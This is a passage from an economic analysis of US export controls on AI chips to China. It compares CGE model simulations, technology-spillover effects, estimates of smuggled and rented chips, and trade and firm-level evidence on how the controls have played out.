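The United States loses more than China when the two stop sharing technology because $\phi$, the weight of technology capital in production, is 0.062 for the United States and 0.0062 for China. Even if all the world's technology capital were American, an 80% cut in access would directly lower China's output of intermediate goods by only 1%. Jinji and Ozawa calculated $\phi$ from recorded foreign investment, which does not include technology that companies copy or learn from published research, so the figure for China may understate its dependence on foreign technology.

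The model probably overstates American dependence on China. The weight $\eta_i$ is the same for every user, so American factories in the model rely on Chinese technology in proportion to China's importance in the world. Yet China supplied only 0.73% of foreign investment in the United States. The equal losses in the last row therefore deserve little confidence.

Jinji and Ozawa also simulated American export controls against all countries, with a 20% rise in trade costs. American welfare fell by 0.61%, while China's rose by 0.01%. The sensitive goods in this model include cars, medicines and aircraft, so the result is more relevant to broad export restrictions than to chip controls.

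### Export controls in the Peking University model

Ma and colleagues come closest to the actual policy, because they simulate American controls on exports to China alone. Their model has 23 sectors and covers 17 economies plus the rest of the world. They represent the controls as an export tariff of 30% or 100% on six sectors with military uses, including electronics, machinery and chemicals. They also ran one version with technology fixed and another with research fixed but ideas still spreading through trade.

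| Change in real income, % | Technology fixed | Only the spread of ideas responds | Research responds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 30% tariff | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.39 |
| China, 100% tariff | −0.04 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| United States, 30% tariff | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| United States, 100% tariff | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

China's loss grows more than tenfold when technology can respond. By comparison, Cheong and colleagues' second closure roughly doubled China's loss. With technology fixed, China's losses are close to the 0.018% of GDP that Cui and colleagues found for an American ban, although the two studies differ in almost everything else.

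Much of the additional loss comes from industries that the controls don't cover. Under the 100% tariff, the technology level falls by 4.6% in Chinese electronics and by 2.2% in services, because service firms learn from other sectors. That raises costs by about 0.9% in electronics and 0.4% in services, but services are a far larger part of the economy.

There is better evidence for the strength of this effect than for $\beta$. Ma and colleagues measured how often patents in one country cite patents from another, and how those citations respond to trade. To isolate the effect of trade, they used changes in trade that came from growing demand in the importing country or from better air transport. On average, 10% more trade led to about 3% more citations. The estimate for electronics is lower, and using a separate estimate for each sector reduces the technology loss in Chinese electronics by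 30%. Citations are an imperfect measure because chip makers keep much of their production knowledge secret and engineers can read a foreign patent without importing anything.

For the United States, allowing technology to respond can change the estimated effect from a loss to a gain. Ma and colleagues combined the 30% export tariff with a 30% American tariff on Chinese goods and a 10% Chinese tariff in return. American real income fell by 0.15% with technology fixed, but rose by 0.62% when technology could respond.

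All these figures compare one long-run equilibrium with another, so they don't show whether China's loss would take five years or fifty to appear. A ban would probably cost the United States more than the export tariff, because the tariff brings the US government revenue and a ban would not.

### Research that depends on sales to China

If research depends on sales, losing the Chinese market could weaken American chip companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank, estimated that they would lose $77 billion in sales after a complete split from China. In 2025 it estimated that such a split would also reduce their research spending by 24%. These figures are consistent with a fixed ratio of research to sales, since $77 billion is 24% of the companies' annual sales of roughly $320 billion.

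The estimate, which doesn't come from a CGE model, assigns fixed gains to foreign rivals. It holds prices constant and assumes that American companies don't find other customers for their chips. These assumptions favour the case of ITIF, which opposes broad export controls. If Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere, as it probably could in 2026, it loses little revenue and has no reason to cut research.

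In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a 100% export tariff reduces American electronics research by only 1.0%. That may be too low, because a tariff leaves some sales in place and the trade data count chips by where companies make them, so Nvidia's sales of Taiwanese-made processors hardly affect American research in the model. ITIF counts sales by company, which is a better measure for this question. For AI chips, the reduction probably lies between the two estimates, and closer to the lower one while buyers are waiting for chips.

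ITIF's assumptions also imply that the controls largely fail. If Korean and European companies replace most of the American chips, China keeps most of its supply.

### Slowing China down or speeding it up

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese companies will fall behind without foreign technology, while critics argue that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market and the money to catch up. Ma and colleagues derive both outcomes from a simplified model of two identical countries that trade freely until one taxes its exports to the other. The table shows the effects of a 1% export tax on an industry that receives 10% of consumer spending, using the illustrative values $\theta = 4$ and $\xi = 0.5$.

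| Change, % | Target's research | Target's technology | Exporter's research | Exporter's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay at home | +2.3 | +1.1 | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Ideas cross the border | +1.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

If ideas do not spread between countries, the target country's technology depends only on its own research, which expands as foreign competition weakens. If they do spread, both countries draw on a common pool of research, which shrinks because the exporter's research falls by more than the target's rises.

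The pool shrinks because the tax takes money out of the industry. Buyers pay more, the exporting country's government collects the difference, and that country's residents spend only a tenth of it on the industry's products. A ban raises no such revenue. If sellers kept the scarcity rent and spent it on research, the pool might not shrink. When countries buy mostly domestic goods, as real countries do, less trade also means that fewer foreign ideas reach the target.

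In the full model, additional Chinese research offsets very little of the damage, reducing China's loss from 0.42% to 0.39% under the 30% tariff. In electronics, the sector that contains AI chips, Chinese research falls by 2.5% under the 100% tariff, although it grows in chemicals, machinery and transport equipment. One possible reason is that Chinese electronics companies lose foreign customers as their technology falls behind.

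There is some historical evidence for the supporters' view. When Ma and colleagues simulated the opening of trade between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, Chinese industries that faced more import competition did less research but advanced faster, which matches studies of real Chinese companies. But China was much further behind then, and losing imports does more harm when the technology gap is larger. In the earlier example of a country that imports 30% of its inputs, ending the imports reduces the flow of ideas by 43% if the foreign technology level is four times the country's own, but by only 25% if the two levels are equal.

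The critics' case is stronger with learning by doing. Suppose a Chinese company makes a chip for 1.5 that foreign companies sell for 1. It has made 5 units so far, and each doubling of its total output cuts its cost per unit by 20%. At one unit a year, it needs almost 13 years to bring that cost down to 1. If an embargo raises its sales to four units a year, it needs a little over three years.

If foreign costs fall by 20% a year in the meantime, foreign companies will be selling the chip for about 0.5 when the Chinese company reaches 1. Both sides can then be right, because the embargo will have made the Chinese company much better than it would otherwise have been, but it will be further behind its foreign competitors than when it started.

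Learning by doing also requires the company to expand. The American controls cover chip-making machines as well as chips, and a company that can't buy those machines may be unable to make four units a year however many customers it has. A simulation of chip controls alone would therefore overstate how much the protected market helps. On the other hand, neither set of equations includes Chinese government funding for research that sales don't cover.

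In Ma and colleagues' model, the best American policy depends on how much the United States values lowering China's income. If it cares only about its own income, it should subsidise electronics exports to China by 65%, because larger sales pay for more research. This raises American real income by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If it would give up 0.1% of its own income to lower China's by 1%, it should tax those exports at 500%, the highest rate the researchers allowed. The subsidy result depends on American electronics research more than quadrupling, which is hard to believe. It also depends on the US government being unable to subsidise production directly. When it can, the best export subsidy falls to 0.1%.

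### AI chips as a source of productivity in every industry

All these models treat electronics as one industry among many, but AI could raise productivity wherever people use it. A CGE model can capture part of this effect by including data centres that buy chips and sell computing services to other industries. In such a model, losing a few chips costs the economy roughly what buyers would have paid for them.

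The loss is larger if AI also brings benefits that buyers don't pay for, for example because companies copy each other's successful uses of it. In the one-good chip economy, this adds a term to the production function:

$$Q = \left(\frac{M}{5}\right)^{g}K^{0.40}L^{0.55}M^{0.05}$$

As before, $M$ is the number of chips and 5 is its base-year value. With capital and employment fixed, halving chip imports lowers GDP by 0.95% if $g = 0$ and by 4.4% if $g = 0.05$. The chip price rises to 1.93 in the first case and 1.87 in the second, so a modeller could infer almost nothing about the size of $g$ from the chip market.

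A modeller who thinks AI matters more than the base-year data suggest might instead double the chips' share of costs to 0.10. The exponent on chips is then the same as with $g = 0.05$, but the loss is only 1.9%, because the country also stops paying for the chips it doesn't get. A modeller who uses both a higher cost share and a large $g$ can count the same benefit twice.

The choice of $g$ also changes the result for the country imposing the controls. If the chips China can't buy go to American data centres, and an economy like the one in the example receives 25% more chips, its GDP at base prices falls by 0.1% without the unpaid benefits and rises by 1.1% with them. A study that leaves out these benefits may therefore understate both the harm to China and the gain to the United States.

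AI could also speed up research, in which case fewer chips would slow growth as well as lower the level of output. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and this contribution varies with the square root of the available computing power. Halving the computing power would then lower growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, leaving productivity 2.9% lower after ten years than it would otherwise be. A model can show this loss only if its baseline includes the growth from AI. Cui and colleagues built their baseline mostly on forecasts from April 2022, which did not include an AI boom, so their simulated embargo could remove little of that growth.

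The relevant measure of computing power is how much a country's companies use, wherever the chips are. A Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia still gets the productivity gain, and one that downloads a finished AI model needs far fewer chips than the company that trained it. A CGE model that ties Chinese productivity to chip imports would miss both effects.

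## Missing data, and predictions set against observed trade

Even chip imports, the quantity these models reduce, are hard to measure. Official statistics group AI chips with other products and largely miss the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

### What the tables and customs codes contain

Customs statistics are only somewhat finer than the GTAP sector that combines AI chips with phones and laptops. Countries share product codes only up to the sixth digit, and no six-digit code is specific to AI chips. An AI processor sold as a bare chip has the same code as the controller in a washing machine. Bonnet and colleagues used 32 codes to represent the semiconductor production chain. Thirteen of them cover finished products, including solar cells, light-emitting diodes and electrical switches. None of the 32 covers servers, although many AI chips cross borders inside servers.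 The rules of October 2022 and November 2023 each affected 11 of the 13 finished-product codes. Much of the trade that the study counts as controlled therefore consists of chips that the rules don't restrict.

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, matched the controlled products to ten-digit customs codes, which are more precise. But each country sets its own digits after the sixth, so a study that compares exporters cannot use the ten-digit codes.

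The tables are also old, with 2017 the most recent year in version 11 of the GTAP database. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $115.3 billion two years later. In the quarter that ended in October 2026 it was $107.6 billion. At that rate, a table for 2022 would understate the market almost thirtyfold, and a table for 2024 almost fourfold. Modellers usually update old tables by projecting each sector's growth, but a projection for all electronics spreads the growth in AI chips across other products, such as phones and cameras.

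Dollar values also don't show how much computing power is traded. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices took about five years to double. A dollar therefore buys more than five times as much computing power as it did five years earlier. The researchers also estimate that looser American controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A model that represents the controls as a cut in the dollar value of electronics trade has no variable for that gap.

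### The cost of averaging

Suppose a country spends 100 on electronics, including 10 on AI chips. An embargoing country supplies 8 of those 10 and no other electronics. The formula for the loss of a supplier, $(1-\theta)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$, gives the factor by which cost rises under different treatments of the sector.

| Treatment of electronics | Rise in the cost of electronics |
|---|---|
| One sector, elasticity of 4 between suppliers | 2.8% |
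| AI chips separate, elasticity of 4 between their suppliers | 5.5% |
| AI chips separate, elasticity of 2 between their suppliers | 17% |
| The same, and chips and other electronics are poor substitutes | 26% |

In the first row, the country loses a supplier of 8% of its electronics. In the second, it loses a supplier of 80% of its AI chips, and their price rises by 71%. The loss doubles, even though the elasticity between suppliers is the same, because Korean phones can no longer replace the missing processors. The middle rows assume an elasticity of 1 between AI chips and other electronics, and the last row assumes 0.5.

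Lowering the merged sector's elasticity to about 1.5 would give a 17% rise. But the model would then predict the same rise if the country lost a supplier of 8 units of phones, when the correct figure is 2.8%, so no single elasticity is right for both embargoes.

### Smuggled and rented computing power

The often-quoted figure of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank. It is the median of a simulation whose results range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The simulation extrapolates from known cases in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China, or real cloud companies act as fronts and re-export part of what they buy. The median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the computing capacity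 for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

A later paper, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smuggling through the end of 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press reports, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales.

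The two calculations gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. The sellers'-side calculation also uses much of CNAS's method and several of its assumptions, so the two organisations' figures are not independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents, so if the 660,000 figure is right, China obtained more foreign computing power illegally than legally.

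Omitting these chips can make the simulated GDP loss several times too large. In the one-good chip economy, suppose that recorded imports fall from 5 to 2.5 but another 1.25 arrive unrecorded. The true cut is then 25% rather than 50%, and with capital and employment fixed, GDP falls by 0.19% rather than 0.95%. Residents can still lose much more than the fall in GDP if foreign smugglers collect the scarcity rent.

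Smuggling does leave some trace in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. GTAP, however, reconciles conflicting reports into a single figure for each trade flow, so the discrepancy does not appear in the database that modellers use.

Rented chips are even harder to find because they never enter China. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary signs the contract, China doesn't record an import of computing services either. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. Chinese customers would need to rent only 7% of those to match the median estimate for all smuggled chips.

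Statistical offices could in principle draw up input–output accounts for computing power, showing where the chips are, which cloud companies rent them out and which industries use them. A modeller could then trace the effects of a chip ban through cloud prices to the companies that depend on AI, as economists trace the effects of a steel tariff on car makers.

The data for such a table mostly don't exist. Analysts know roughly how many chips Nvidia sells, but much less about who buys them and very little about which Chinese companies rent which chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that uses customs records to estimate countries' shares of AI-chip imports. It helps show where the chips go, but not who uses them. The American rule of November 2026 may generate some of the missing records, since it gives suppliers a reason to ask how much computing power a data centre will provide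 to Chinese companies.

### Splitting the sector and varying the elasticities

A modeller can create a separate AI-chip industry by splitting every payment to or from the electronics industry in two. With 13 regions, as in the model of Cui and colleagues, this requires 156 new bilateral trade flows, plus a cost structure and a set of customers for each region. Customs codes don't identify these flows, so the modeller has to piece them together from company reports and guesswork. The new industry also needs its own elasticities, and there is no long record of AI-chip trade to estimate them from.

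In *systematic sensitivity analysis*, the modeller gives each uncertain elasticity a range, solves the model at selected points and reports the spread of results. This is much better than reporting a single number, but it tests only the parameters that the model contains. In the example above, varying the elasticity of the merged electronics sector from 2 to 6 gives cost increases between 1.7% and 8.7%. The split versions give 17% and 26%, far outside that range, so a reader who saw only the sensitivity analysis would be confident in the wrong answer.

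The analysis also has to cover the choice of closure, which changed the loss in the one-good economy far more than did varying the elasticity within a plausible range around 1.

### A global model, a national model and interviews

Chu and Hsu (2020) joined two models to get more detail in *美中經貿衝突對臺灣產業之經濟影響評估*, a study of how the US–China conflict affects Taiwan's industries. They first used GTAP to simulate mutual American and Chinese tariffs of 10% and 25%. Then they fed the resulting changes in Taiwan's import and export prices into a model of Taiwan alone, which has 170 industries and separates semiconductors from computers and communications equipment.

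Chu and Hsu updated the national model's 2011 input–output table using a form of closure swap. They fixed the known growth of GDP, consumption, investment and trade from 2012 to 2015, and let the model adjust technology and tastes to fit.

Interviews with managers and specialists in chip making, testing, circuit boards and measuring instruments shaped the rest of the simulation. In the first scenario, China buys more American chips to reduce its trade surplus, which reduces Taiwan's chip exports by almost $6 billion a year. In the second, American rules stop Taiwanese companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Chu and Hsu estimate the resulting loss at $6.7 billion, because Taiwanese suppliers accounted for about a tenth of Huawei's $67 billion of purchases.

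| Change in Taiwan, % | 10% tariffs, China buys American chips | 25% tariffs, Huawei ban |
|---|---|---|
| GDP (from GTAP) | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| Semiconductor output | −0.45 | −0.52 |
| Semiconductor exports | −1.15 | −1.36 |
| Semiconductor employment | −2.56 | −2.96 |
| Computer output | +0.11 | −0.60 |

GTAP alone could not have shown chips and computers moving in opposite directions in the first scenario. The GDP effect is tiny compared with the forecasts Chu and Hsu collected from banks and research institutes, which ranged from a 3% loss to a 2.1% gain.

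Some of the industry detail is more limited than it appears. GTAP has only one electronics sector, so the national model received the same price changes for semiconductors, circuit boards, computers and three other industries. Differences between those industries come from the national model and the interview-based shock. The national model's results are also not fed back into the global model, so the shortage of Taiwanese chips never raises their price in China.

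Simulated semiconductor exports fall by only 1.36%, although the $6.7 billion shock equals nearly 7% of Taiwan's integrated-circuit exports in 2019, which were about 30% of its $329 billion total. If the whole shock entered the model, other customers must have taken about four-fifths of the lost sales. Semiconductor employment falls almost six times as much as output, probably because the closure held the industry's physical capital fixed and the industry adjusted by cutting jobs.

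Expert interviews can reveal an unrealistic shock before it enters a model, but they also make the result harder to test. Chu and Hsu asked the same experts to help set the scenarios and to judge whether the estimates were reasonable, so agreement between the model and the experts does not independently confirm either.

### Exports after the American controls

Observed trade provides a better check. Bonnet and colleagues used monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. In simplified form, they estimated

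$$\beta = (\Delta_{TC}-\Delta_{TO})-(\Delta_{UC}-\Delta_{UO})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the logarithm of exports, $T$ and $U$ stand for targeted and untargeted products, and $C$ and $O$ stand for China and other destinations. If China's whole economy slows, exports of both kinds of product to China fall and the difference cancels out. The same happens if a targeted product becomes less popular everywhere.

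| Change in exports of targeted products to China | Chip-making equipment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no clear change | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | no clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | no clear change | no clear change |

The American and Japanese figures for chips are imprecise. The 95% interval for the American figure runs from a 39% fall to no change.

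The increase in European, Japanese and Singaporean equipment sales looks like the trade diversion in the simulations, but it is far larger than a GTAP-style model would predict. American equipment sales did not clearly fall, so Chinese buyers were buying more in total, not just replacing lost American machines. Bonnet and colleagues think many were stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed their own controls. Recursive dynamic models cannot produce such stockpiling.

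China was subsidising new chip plants at the same time, and the study's design cannot fully separate the resulting demand for equipment from the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, their estimate of the average increase in equipment exports from third countries fell from 66% to 37%, and the true effect of the controls may be smaller still.

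For chips, the evidence on diversion is weak. In Cui and colleagues' simulation of an American-only embargo, most other suppliers sold China about 1% more electronics. The study of observed trade finds no average change in third countries' chip exports, but its 95% interval runs from −12% to +14%, too wide to confirm or reject an effect that small. Exports were about 16% higher in the month the controls began but between 23% and 36% lower eight to ten months later, a reversal that the average does not show and a static model would miss.

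The comparison is clearer for Taiwan, which gained slightly in the simulated American-only embargo but whose actual chip exports to China fell by a quarter. The foreign direct product rule probably explains the difference. A simulation that assumes the controls don't apply to Taiwan predicts the wrong direction of change in Taiwan's chip trade with China.

One prediction matches observed trade fairly well. In the simulations of Cui and colleagues, Chinese electronics companies sold more to domestic customers and exported less. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that China's exports of targeted chips fell by about 18%, while its share of world chip production rose. This comparison is cruder than the one in the table, and Bonnet and colleagues attribute much of the additional production to plants that China had planned years earlier.

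They also looked for goods reaching China through Southeast Asia and found no significant rise in American chip exports to the region. But the product codes they used leave out servers, for which the Malaysian and Chinese records differ by $3.2 billion.

### American suppliers that lost customers

CGE models with market clearing assume that a company barred from one market sells elsewhere, if necessary at a lower price. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined what happens to such companies. It used the dates on which the US government added Chinese customers to its export-control lists, and compared those customers' American suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China.

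The affected suppliers cut ties with more Chinese customers than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the lists, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Over the next three years, they found no significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to the comparison group, but investment did not fall significantly.

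A simulation that cuts only the banned trade therefore leaves out the further trade that exporters give up out of caution. The lack of replacement customers is more consistent with the fixed-price model of Bhattathiripad and Veetil, in which some displaced trade finds no new partner, than with instant market clearing. This comparison is imperfect because Crosignani and colleagues counted customer relationships, and a company can also replace lost sales by selling more to its existing customers. Most of their data also predate the AI boom, and Nvidia in 2026, with buyers waiting, is much better placed to replace lost sales than a typical supplier in that sample.

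The study's most quoted result is a loss of $130 billion in market value, from an average abnormal fall in share prices of 2.5%. Crosignani and colleagues measured this across 250 events between 2010 and 2022, in which customers of 156 suppliers were added to a list. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a summary by another Washington think tank, wrongly presents it as the reaction to the chip rules of 7 October 2022. The $130 billion is also not comparable with an annual loss of GDP, because market value reflects all the profits that investors expect in future. At a discount rate of 8%, the loss corresponds to about $10 billion a year.

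In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) used records of individual export transactions to study the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. They found that affected companies became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia. These companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

The opposite happened in the example of the Taiwan-sized chip exporter, where a ban on $10 billion of chips raised other exports by $7.8 billion. Those additional exports, however, could come from any company in the country. If a barred company shrinks and its former workers help other companies export more, Basker and Kamal would observe the first effect in their affected group, while the model's result is the sum of both. Their finding does count against a model in which each company simply redirects its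 own sales. For example, a company that has spread the cost of an export department over all its markets may find some of them unprofitable once it loses one.

### Comparisons between companies and national totals

Suppose a supplier loses its Chinese customers and dismisses 100 engineers, and a similar company not subject to the controls hires 60 of them. A study that compares the two companies finds a gap of 160 jobs, although national employment has fallen by 40. In a CGE model with the standard GTAP closure, all 100 engineers find work, so total employment does not fall.

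Neither method gives the right number, because the comparison counts the 60 engineers twice and the model assumes that the 40 who are still unemployed have found work. Trade studies can also double-count. If chips that can't go to China go to India instead, exports to other destinations rise, and the estimated fall in exports to China is too large. The comparison also misses effects that all companies share, such as a lower wage or a weaker currency, because they cancel out.

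Regressions also cannot evaluate a ban that no government has tried, such as a worldwide embargo, or add up gains and losses across households. A CGE model can do both, but the modeller must specify how firms and households behave. The two methods are most useful together. A modeller could simulate the controls of 2022 and 2023, calculate $\beta$ from the simulated exports as Bonnet and colleagues did from real ones, and adjust the elasticities until the two values agree. Many elasticities would pass that test for American chips, because the interval runs from −39% to zero. The Taiwanese and equipment results would be harder to match, and comparing the simulation with them would expose a wrong assumption about who obeys the rules or about stockpiling.

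### How earlier forecasts turned out

Economists have seldom checked CGE forecasts against what later happened. In the best-known check, in 2005, Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota, compared three prominent models of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with what happened after it took effect in 1994. The models greatly underestimated the growth of trade among the United States, Canada and Mexico, and poorly predicted which industries' trade would grow most. One predicted that Mexico's exports would rise by about half relative to its GDP, but they more than tripled between 1988 and 1999.

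Part of that miss came from the collapse of the peso at the end of 1994, which made Mexican goods cheap and which no model of tariff cuts could have predicted. A fair test has to include such events in the model. Kehoe and two colleagues had done this in 1995 for a model of Spain's entry into the European Community. Once they included the fall in oil prices and a bad harvest, the model matched the changes in relative prices and industries' output well.

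The NAFTA models' more troubling failure was on products that the three countries had hardly traded before. Trade in many of these products grew fastest, but in a model with Armington demand, a flow that starts near zero stays near zero. Chip controls create similar new flows, such as AI servers that reach China through Malaysia.
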